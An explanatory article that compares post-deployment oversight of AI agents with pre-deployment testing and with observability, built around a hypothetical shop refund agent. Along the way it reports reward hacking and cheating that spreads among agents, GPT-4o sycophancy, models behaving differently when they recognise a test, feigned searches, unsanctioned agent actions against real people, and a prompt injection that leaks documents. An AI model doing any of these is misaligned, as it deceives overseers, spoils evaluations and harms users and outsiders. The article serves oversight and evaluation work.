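# Post-deployment oversight of AI agents: how it differs from pre-deployment testing and from observability

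## Deployed agents and the three ways of checking them

Post-deployment oversight of an AI agent means continually judging whether the agent, while in use, follows the rules and serves the purposes that apply to it. Whoever is responsible for judging the agent also has the power to step in. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools (a search, a database query, a payment) and acting on other systems. Companies now let agents write software, answer customers and spend money. An agent can pass every test before release, run without a technical fault and leave a complete record of its work, but still break a rule or work against its owner's purpose.

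People check agents in three ways. They test an agent before deployment to decide whether it is fit to release. Observability lets them use the records a running agent emits to work out what it did. In oversight, a supervisor judges whether the agent is currently doing what it should, and acts if it is not. The same staff and software often serve all three, so a company that has one can easily believe it has the others.

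### Agents and the organisations behind them

An agent is more than its model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, describe it as a model set inside a control loop, with an interface, a representation of where the task stands and a set of permissions. The loop runs like this: the model proposes a next step, the surrounding software carries it out, the result comes back to the model, and the model chooses another step in the light of it. Zhu and Cai write the whole arrangement as

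S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model and H the harness, meaning the software that builds the prompts, offers the tools, handles the credentials and decides when to stop. E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to the system.

Changing any of the formula's four terms changes the system being checked. If the same model is given a higher spending limit or connected to a different customer database, earlier evidence about its conduct may no longer hold, even though the model itself is unchanged. Zhu and Cai leave the people an agent affects out of the formula. A customer may bear the consequences of an agent's decision without having delegated anything to it, and needs a separate way to complain.

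An AI agent that performs well in one setting may not do so in another, as a small commercial trial shows. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude was supposed to make a profit while choosing stock, setting prices and managing inventory. It found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month, the machine had lost money. Anthropic later repeated the trial with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A vending machine trial is thin evidence about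 agents in general.

The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer uses the agent for its own purposes. A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act also distinguishes between providing a general-purpose model and building a system on top of it, which different companies may do. Under the Act, the deployer is whoever uses that system under its own authority.

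The company that made the model usually has more technical expertise, while the deployer knows more about the customers, rules and other systems that the agent will encounter. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once the model is built into a particular agent, with particular tools, and used in a particular place. If they are right, some risks have to be managed where the agent is used, however careful the provider has been.

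Deployment begins earlier than many firms would say. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation" as post-deployment. A firm that lets an agent answer one real customer in fifty has therefore deployed it, even if the firm calls this a pilot. A trial that uses copied data and serves no real customers is still a test.

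*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The figures are self-reported, and the 40% excludes organisations reported as piloting agents. NIST's wording counts a pilot with real customers as deployment, so the share of large organisations with some agent in deployment is probably higher.

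### A shop's refund agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to handle 200,000 refund requests a month, or about one every thirteen seconds, day and night. The agent may refund up to $200 per order, within 30 days of delivery. Beyond these two limits, the shop wants to keep its honest customers and stop fraud.

The shop is the deployer. It bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's model, so the vendor and the model's maker are both developers. The shop's customer-service department runs the agent day to day. If staff spent two minutes reading each request, the reading alone would take about 6,700 hours a month, roughly the working time of forty people.

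Each run of the agent leaves a trace, an ordered record of its inputs, model calls, tool calls and outputs. Here is a shortened example.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Input | A customer writes that the headphones in an order do not switch on, and asks for a refund |
| 14:02:08 | Model call | Plan: look up the order, then the customer's account |
| 14:02:10 | Tool call, order lookup | One pair of headphones, $180; delivery 19 days ago; no earlier refund on this order |
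| 14:02:12 | Tool call, account lookup | Account 14 months old; 23 orders; three refunds in the past 90 days, each for an item the customer reported as faulty |
| 14:02:15 | Model call | Delivery within 30 days; amount under $200; decision: approve |
| 14:02:16 | Tool call, payment | $180 refund to the customer's card; status: success |
| 14:02:18 | Output | Message to the customer: the money is on its way, and there is no need to send the headphones back |

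The run took eleven seconds, and no call returned an error.

### An unsettled vocabulary

Software engineers monitored live systems long before they had AI agents to monitor. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 the field was coalescing around DevOps, a practice that joins software development to operation and builds automated testing and monitoring into the path between them. DevOps aimed partly to move quality checks earlier, so that teams caught faults before release. MLOps later brought automated monitoring to traditional machine-learning systems, and firms have since proposed LLMOps for large language models and AgentOps for agents. The practices carried over more smoothly than the terminology, which Rao and colleagues call nascent. They define monitoring very broadly, as any type of measurement, including tracking, evaluation and data gathering. By that definition, a chart of the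 refund agent's response times counts as monitoring even if no one acts on it.

Lawyers and regulators worried instead about who remains in charge. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires humans to oversee high-risk AI systems, a class that includes only some agents. The EU has delayed the Act's obligations for these systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Partly in response to such rules, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people both monitor a system and intervene when needed. Under this definition, monitoring is only part of oversight, so a chart that nobody acts on would not be enough.

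The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It also allows for oversight before deployment, but treats real-time oversight as likely to matter most because the operator can still act before a decision takes effect.

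Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define the terms differently. They criticize writers on AI for using "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, and they reserve "control" for operational measures, taken in advance or in real time, that prevent failures. They use "oversight" for reviewing what has already happened and for policy and governance, and "supervision" for control and oversight together. However, they also count red-teaming before deployment, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, as oversight. They note similar confusion in writing on company boards, citing a 2017 review by Cullen and Brennan which found that some definitions treated control, monitoring and oversight as synonyms.

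Part of the difficulty is deciding where a system ends. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One manager may describe the inspector as an overseer of the line, while another may describe the line and inspector together as a single system. Manheim and Homewood regard the choice as a decision for management, but one that can change how the organisation manages the system. Similarly, a shop may treat a program that checks each refund before the money leaves as a component of the agent or as a check on it.

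Researchers and vendors who write about agents have added their own uses of the term "oversight". Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three oversight practices: steering, in which users shape an agent's task and permissions before it starts; real-time monitoring; and auditing after the event. Prefactor's *AI Oversight*, an entry in a vendor's glossary, defines oversight as "ongoing supervision" that either people or automated controls can carry out. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, allow technology to support the overseers but define oversight itself as a human activity.

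Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use the word differently again, in the phrase "scalable oversight". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight to align a model during training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Someone working on the first problem may never look at a deployed agent.

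Suppose the shop adds a rule that holds any refund above $150 until a clerk approves it. Manheim and Homewood would call the clerk's approval "control", Gaube and colleagues would call it real-time oversight, and Data & Society would say the shop was "steering" when it wrote the rule. All three descriptions are accurate, so the shop doesn't need to choose between them.

It is more useful to sort checks on agents by when they happen and what powers the person or system doing them has. Trials that inform the decision to release an agent are testing, even when a regulator would call them oversight. Measurement and record-keeping during use are monitoring, and they contribute to observability to the extent that they help someone reconstruct what the agent did. Oversight requires an assigned supervisor who judges the deployed agent against a standard (a rule, a norm or a purpose) and has the power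 to intervene. The supervisor may be a person, a team or another AI system.

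## What testing before deployment can establish

Suppose the shop tries out its refund agent on 3,000 invented requests before release, and the agent decides every one of them correctly. The shop really wants to know about the 200,000 requests it will get next month. To reason from one to the other, it has to assume that:

- the test requests resemble the real ones;
- the system stays the same after release;
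- the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

The 3,000 results cannot themselves show that any of these assumptions is true.

### How much a clean result proves

Even if all three assumptions hold, a clean result leaves room for failures. Let p be the probability that the agent gets a request wrong. If the runs are independent of one another, the probability of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that probability at 5%:

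(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%. That is the meaning of 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

If the agent passes 3,000 tests without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is one wrong decision in a thousand. At 200,000 requests a month, that allows up to 200 wrong decisions a month. The agent may do much better, but these tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one wrong decision a month, the shop would need 600,000 clean runs, equal to three months of traffic.

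The runs also have to be independent. Suppose staff wrote 100 requests and had software reword each one thirty times. If the agent treats all thirty wordings of a request alike, the shop has tested only 100 cases. The bound is then about 3%, or 6,000 wrong decisions a month.

Rare cases are even harder to test. If 1% of requests are attempts at fraud and the tests have the same mix, only 30 of the 3,000 tests involve fraud. Thirty clean runs put the failure rate for fraud below about 10%, so up to about 200 of the 2,000 monthly attempts could succeed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a more extreme example, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. By the formula above, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of producing it even once.

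All these figures assume that whoever grades the runs notices every wrong decision, and AI graders make mistakes of their own.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

Customers can write anything to the refund agent, and the agent chooses its own steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can list all the action sequences and failures of such a flexible system. They add that testing an agent over many steps costs much more than testing single answers, so most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage. The refund agent has only three tools and two fixed limits, which makes it easier to test thoroughly than an agent that can write and run any program. Even so, Rao and colleagues point out that AI outputs typically vary for the same input, so one correct answer to a request doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct.

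Testers often choose difficult cases on purpose, which helps them find failures but makes it hard to estimate how common those failures will be in use. Williams and colleagues compared how well two sets of prompts predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when a new model went into use. One set was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave, and the other was a uniform sample of ordinary conversations. Where the rate changed by at least half, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give, while the ordinary conversations did so in 12 of 13. Thirteen cases is a small number, and these were chats rather than agents' tasks. Both sets came from real users, so realistic wording alone did not make the difficult prompts representative.

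Tests also have to cover the right faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the users' response.

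The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI later called the decision to release "the wrong call".

The A/B test used real people with real requests, so its cases were very realistic. The problem was that OpenAI measured ratings and usage, which show whether people like a model's answers, and people often like flattery. The shop could make the same mistake by judging its agent on customer satisfaction, since a customer who gets an undeserved refund will probably be satisfied.

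### Whether the system stays the same

The April 2025 update was one of several. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new training. If the model beneath the refund agent changes that often, test results for the old version soon no longer apply to the agent in use. Frequent changes to the agent's software, tools and permissions have the same effect.

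Failure rates can drift even between releases. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT over several months and found that the rate typically varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. They could not fully separate the causes, because OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during the same periods. Some of the drift may have come from users asking for different things, but a deployer has to deal with it whatever the cause.

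An agent's surroundings can also change how it behaves, particularly when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with each design recorded beforehand. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code aimed at the faulty test to make it pass.

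When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, in which an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too.

The instructions caused part of that jump. Agents in teams also read a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no teammate to copy. In a separate experiment that measured the effect of the example more cleanly, a single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for the model used in most of the study, and from 9% to 86% for another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1.

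Cheating also spread when nothing in the record marked it as accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still copied them.

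These rates don't apply directly to refunds. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used the same model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. How far cheating spreads depends on the model and the task.

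The study still shows why a shop that runs several agents should not test them only one at a time. If each refund agent reads the notes other agents have left in a customer's account, it could copy an improper refund that was marked "approved". Vaid recommends tests in which agents can see one another's graded work. The shop could run such tests before release, but it could not include the notes its agents will write after release.

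### Whether the agent behaves the same when tested

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

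*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 12 models with up to five such questions about 746 records of tests and real use. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The exact ranking is less certain, because the scores also depended on which model had written the real exchanges.

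Both studies asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility in the middle of a task. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined what OpenAI's o3 wrote unprompted in its reasoning. During one stage of training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI was not training it on tests of that kind. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

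The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that finds no misconduct by Fable 5.2 would be weaker evidence of good conduct in use than the same finding for Fable 5.1.

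In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. A model that guesses wrongly what its testers want may therefore look less safe than it is.

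Developers have published little that would let an outsider correct for either effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong writer cheema, examines the company's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers studied the model's internal activity during automated audits and, in 43% of audit records, linked its recognition of a test to a particular choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema points out that the report contains almost no estimate of how much those choices changed or whether they changed for the better.

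Running more tests shrinks the 3/n bound but doesn't solve this problem. If the agent behaves differently in tests, it will do so however many tests the shop runs. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 survey of the evidence, lists several remedies: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests in training, and directly suppressing their awareness of being tested. The shop can manage only the first. It could start by replacing customers called "Test User 12" and orders of exactly $100 with copies of real accounts and orders.

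### What testing does better than later checks

Testing can reveal a fault before any customer is exposed to it. If a shop finds in testing that its AI agent will refund the same order twice, it has time to fix the fault before deployment. A supervisor watching the live agent may also block the first bad refund, but only by recognising the problem as it happens.

Testers also don't have to wait for rare events. If one type of organised fraud reaches the shop twice a month, collecting 1,000 real examples would take more than forty years. Testers could invent 1,000 in a day and run them with the payment tool disconnected. For rare events, it is an advantage that tests do not resemble ordinary traffic. In its summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI rates conventional tests as better than simulated deployment for risks that are rare but severe.

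One failed test can also be more informative than thousands of passed tests. If the agent pays a refund 45 days after delivery, the shop knows without any statistics that the agent can break the 30-day rule. The failure doesn't show how often the agent will break the rule in use, particularly given the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found.

Finally, testing allows a fair comparison between versions. The shop can give the old and new agents the same 3,000 requests and see which ones they decide differently. In live use, the number of wrong refunds might change after an update because of the new version or because customers return different things in January than in June. Even a test comparison can mislead if the newer version is better at recognising tests, a pattern Li and colleagues found within each commercial model family.

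### Where testing ends and use begins

Companies often try out agents on real requests or in live systems, which makes it less clear whether they are testing the agent or using it.

In a **staged release**, a company gives an agent to a few users before everyone else. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model, added monitoring of whole runs and restored limited access. Its staff were using the model for real work, so this was deployment under Rao and colleagues' definition. It was also a trial, because the results helped OpenAI decide whether to deploy the model more widely.

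**Running in parallel.** The shop could send every real request to the agent while a clerk continued to make the actual decisions. The shop would record the agent's decisions but not carry them out, so they wouldn't affect customers. This would test the agent on current requests, with few signs that it was being tested. However, customers would be replying to the clerk. If the agent would have asked for a photograph of the broken headphones, the shop wouldn't find out how the agent would have handled the reply. Parallel running is therefore better for checking single decisions than long exchanges.

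Williams and colleagues replayed conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the misbehaviour in those replies to forecast how often it would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. GPT-5.2 judged 5.12% of the replayed conversations to be tests, almost the same share as for real ones, so the method largely avoids the cues that let models recognise conventional tests.

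Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system.

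Replay is harder with agents because their actions change the environment they work in. The shop can't test a new agent by letting it pay last month's refunds again. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. The model used the original run, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. When a model compared real and simulated runs, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

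Testers can stage a request to an agent that is already in use. The shop's fraud team, for example, might place an order under a false name and ask the agent for a refund it should refuse. Any money the agent pays comes back to the shop. But a staged task can also affect people who have no part in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they could do if misused. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that during one such test, in July 2026, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

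| Practice | Requests or tasks | Who can bear the consequences | What the results help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Real and current | Users and people the agent deals with | Whether to widen the release |
| Running in parallel | Real and current | No customer, if the agent's decisions stay in the file | Whether to release |
| Replaying traffic | Real but past | No one, if the tools are simulated | Whether to release |
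| Staged request to a live agent | Invented | The shop | Whether to correct or withdraw the agent |
| Test with open internet access | Invented | Possibly outsiders | How dangerous the model could be |

Testing and supervision are easier to tell apart by what the shop is judging than by the release date. Each version has its own release date, and the shop may be replaying traffic to the next version while customers deal with the current one. In a test, the shop judges a version of the agent to predict many future runs, while a supervisor also has to judge the particular refund in front of them. In a staged release, though, the same refund may serve both purposes.

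The best guide to what protection a trial needs is who bears the consequences. If a run can cost outsiders money or harm them, someone who can stop it has to be watching, even if the organisation calls the run a test. Outsiders needed that protection when AISI tested agents, even though AISI was not deploying them. The shop can safely run its 3,000 invented requests unattended overnight with the payment tool disconnected. If it then lets the agent answer one real customer in fifty, it needs a supervisor from the first request.

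## What observability shows and what it leaves undecided

The word "observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems that change over time. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960 for systems whose internal state nobody can measure directly. He called a system observable if an engineer could work out that state from the system's outputs.

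### Kálmán's test

For linear systems there is an exact test. Suppose that n numbers describe the system's state, and write them as a list x. At each step a matrix A turns the current state into the next one, and a matrix C turns the state into y, the readings on the instruments:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The first reading is C x(0), the next is CA x(0), the one after that is CA² x(0), and so on. Every reading therefore gives the engineer equations about the same unknown, the starting state. Stacking the matrices for the first n readings on top of one another gives the observability matrix:

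O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

The system is observable exactly when the rank of O, its number of independent rows, is n, because solving for n unknowns takes n independent equations. Rows are independent when none can be reproduced by combining the others. Readings after the first n add no new information. The same test applies when someone is steering the system, as long as the engineer knows the inputs and can subtract their effect.

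A car moving at a constant speed has two unknowns, its position and its speed. If the instrument measures position, the rows of O are (1, 0) and (1, 1). These rows are independent, so two readings are enough to work out both unknowns. If the instrument measures only speed, both rows are (0, 1) and the rank is 1. Two cars travelling at the same speed, one ten kilometres from town and the other fifty, would then give the same readings forever. In general, a system is unobservable when two different states can produce the same outputs.

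But even an engineer who knows the car's exact position and speed can't tell whether the driver is speeding without also knowing the speed limit.

### From control theory to software

Software engineers use Kálmán's idea without his test, because nobody can write down the matrix A for a system like an online shop. Observability in software is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on how much engineers can work out about what happened inside a system from the records it emits.

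Zinner (2026) recalls in *The Agent Runtime Has to Become Inspectable* that engineers used to investigate a fault by going to the server where it had happened. In cloud computing, that server might exist for only a few minutes, so engineers came to depend on records of what had happened there. Google's 2010 paper on its Dapper system described how to follow each request across thousands of machines by recording its path.

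Zinner argues that an agent's run disappears in the same way. Once it ends, the text the model was working from is gone unless the software saved it. If the refund agent's software doesn't save the instructions the model received at 14:02, staff may be unable to find out later what they were.

### What goes into a trace

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common conventions for such records, and since 2024 a group within it has been extending them to generative AI. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from the database company Greptime, covers version 1.41 of the conventions. In May 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development", with no public date for a stable version, so field names may change.

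Under these conventions, a trace consists of spans. A span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times and a set of labelled fields. The span for an agent's whole run contains the spans for each step, and a shared identifier links them all.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the data source, any error, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that model companies usually charge for). It also has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered. A general model name can cover several dated versions, so the shop could use the second field to notice that it is no longer getting the version it tested.

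The conventions make recording the content of messages optional and leave it off by default because, as OpenTelemetry warns, messages are likely to contain personal information. Greptime adds that software should record a tool's inputs and outputs only where privacy policies permit. With the default settings, a trace of the $180 refund would show that the agent called the payment tool, how long the call took and that it returned no error. It would not show the amount, the delivery date or the customer's complaint. The shop's trace contains all of these, so the shop must have turned content recording on.

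For sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Anyone judging refunds then needs access to both the trace and the stored content.

A trace can also break off where one company's system meets another's. Greptime describes this problem with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent and the tool's server produced separate traces, with nothing to link them. Newer conventions let the two sides share an identifier, but both have to use it. If the shop's payment company doesn't, the shop's trace ends with whatever that company reported back.

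### Reading the refund trace

The refund trace begins at 14:02:07 with the customer's message that the headphones did not switch on. The trace shows that the message was written, but the customer's word is the only evidence that the headphones were faulty.

A second later the model planned its two lookups. At 14:02:10 the order database returned a record showing one pair of headphones for $180, delivered 19 days earlier, with no previous refund on the order. The trace records what the database held at that moment, so if the courier had entered the wrong delivery date, the trace would include that error.

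At 14:02:12 the account lookup returned three refunds in the past 90 days. The decision, recorded three seconds later, mentions only the delivery date and the amount. The agent had the refund history before it decided, but the trace doesn't show whether the history affected the decision. Salesforce's *Agent Observability* nevertheless lists why an agent chose one tool over another among the questions that observability should answer. A trace can include the reasons a model wrote down, but those may not be all the reasons for what it did.

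At 14:02:16 the payment tool returned success, which means the payment service accepted the instruction. The agent then told the customer to keep the headphones. Neither of the agent's two limits mentions returns, and the trace doesn't show whether the agent had authority to waive a return.

| Question | What the trace provides |
|---|---|
| In what order did things happen? | Both lookups came before the decision, and the decision came before the payment |
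| How long did it take? | Eleven seconds, with the longest gap just before the decision |
| What did it cost to run? | Token counts, omitted from the shortened version, which the shop can multiply by the price |
| Did anything fail? | No call returned an error |
| What data did the agent have? | The customer's message, the order and the account history |
| Was the refund permitted? | The amount and date, but not the limits in force that day |
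| Did the shop owe it? | The customer's complaint, but not the condition of the headphones or the customer's legal rights |
| Was it wise? | The account history, but not how much fraud the shop will accept to keep honest customers |

The last three questions can have different answers. If the headphones had cost $250 and really were faulty, the shop might have owed a refund that the agent had no authority to pay. If the $180 pair works, the agent had permission to pay a refund that the shop did not owe. The shop might still consider that payment wise if arguing with a customer of 14 months would have cost more.

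TinyFish, an AI company, says the gaps exist because the conventions serve developers rather than auditors. A developer looking for a bug finds nearly everything they need, but an auditor would find no field for whether a policy permitted a tool call or whether a person approved it. An operator can use the records to add up what a run consumed, but not to confirm that anyone enforced a spending limit.

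The shop can add its own fields. In guidance on its security blog, Microsoft recommends recording which permissions were in effect during each run. That would help, but the trace still would not establish whether the agent's actions were acceptable.

### Why identical traces can deserve opposite verdicts

A verdict on the refund depends on what the agent did, what it should have done and the surrounding facts. Write V for the verdict, T for the trace, S for the standard and C for the context, meaning relevant facts outside the trace:

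V = f(T, S, C)

A trace alone does not settle the verdict on an agent's conduct, because two identical traces can deserve different verdicts. In the ordinary case, where the limit is $200 and the customer has no other claims, the agent kept to its limits.

Now suppose the shop had cut the limit to $150 at nine that morning, but nobody had updated the agent's instructions. The trace would be identical. The agent would look up the same order, record that the amount was under $200 and pay, but the refund would be $30 over the limit. The staff who forgot the update would be to blame, but the agent would still have applied the wrong limit for five hours while handling about 1,400 requests.

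The context can change the verdict too. Suppose the limit is still $200 and the customer wants $540 back for three pairs of headphones. Expecting that the agent couldn't refund that much on one order, the customer bought each pair separately and now opens three conversations at the same moment, with one claim in each. All three runs look up the account before any of them issues a refund, so each finds the same three old refunds and neither of the other two claims.

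Any one of these runs could have produced the trace above. Each payment is within the limit, but together they total $540, paid without the human approval that the limit was meant to ensure. The customer may be telling the truth about all three pairs. In that case the shop owes the money, but a clerk should still have checked the claim before the agent paid.

Missing facts can also make a valid refund look like a violation. A refund paid 45 days after delivery appears to break the 30-day rule if the reviewer doesn't know that the shop extended the period for Christmas.

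An engineer could reply that these traces record too little, and that the shop should record the standard and the context as well. For the lowered limit, this is good advice. If every payment record included the limit in force, a one-line program could catch the $180 refund. The software would have to take that limit from the shop's current policy. If it used the agent's own settings, the record would still show $200, because nobody updated them.

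The split claim is harder because the customer used three conversations, so a conversation identifier would not connect the three runs. An account number in every trace would connect them, but only for someone who thought to search for simultaneous claims. The shop could add that search after the first such fraud, but a customer could then use three accounts. Each new field moves a piece of S or C into T, but someone or something still has to compare what happened with what should have happened.

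The argument is weaker for some faults. Paying the same refund twice in one run is wrong under any rule the shop would plausibly adopt, so the trace is practically enough to identify the fault. Traces are still necessary, because nobody could have found the excess $30 or the split claim without the amount, the time and the account.

### When observability products also evaluate

Some vendors define observability much more broadly. Salesforce describes it as tracking an agent's logic and actions to ensure "reliability, safety, and alignment with business goals", and includes a phase in which people or other AI models grade the agent's outputs. Microsoft adds evaluation and governance to the traditional logs, metrics and traces, with governance including the enforcement of acceptable behaviour. OpenTelemetry's conventions now include a way to record grades. In one of Greptime's examples, an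 evaluator gives an answer a score of 0.85 and the label "relevant".

Recording an agent's runs, judging them against business goals and enforcing rules can fail separately, so oversight can still be a useful category even if observability includes all three. Selling these functions together makes sense because evaluating a run requires its trace.

If the shop lowers its refund limit from $200 to $150 but the product still checks against $200, the product will record every refund correctly and pass some that exceed the new limit. If the product has the right limit but an engineer has turned off content recording to protect customers' privacy, it will have no refund amounts to check. Someone with authority over refund policy has to fix the outdated limit, while an engineer can fix the missing amounts. A shop that treats both as "observability" problems may assign both to the engineer.

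The broad definitions also don't specify where the goals come from. Salesforce's suggested metrics include success rate per task, number of steps, tool-call accuracy and the ratio of cost to value. The split claim would probably score very well on the first three, because it produced three resolved requests with no wasted steps and no incorrect tool calls. The product could flag a problem only if someone at the shop had specified that resolving requests is not the whole aim.

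Microsoft's own example has a similar gap. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent returns a page with hidden instructions, and the email agent follows them, sending sensitive documents to outsiders. No call fails, so the usual measures of technical health look normal. Microsoft is right that better records of where each piece of text came from would let staff reconstruct the attack. But to recognise it as an attack, staff also need to know who was allowed to receive the documents.

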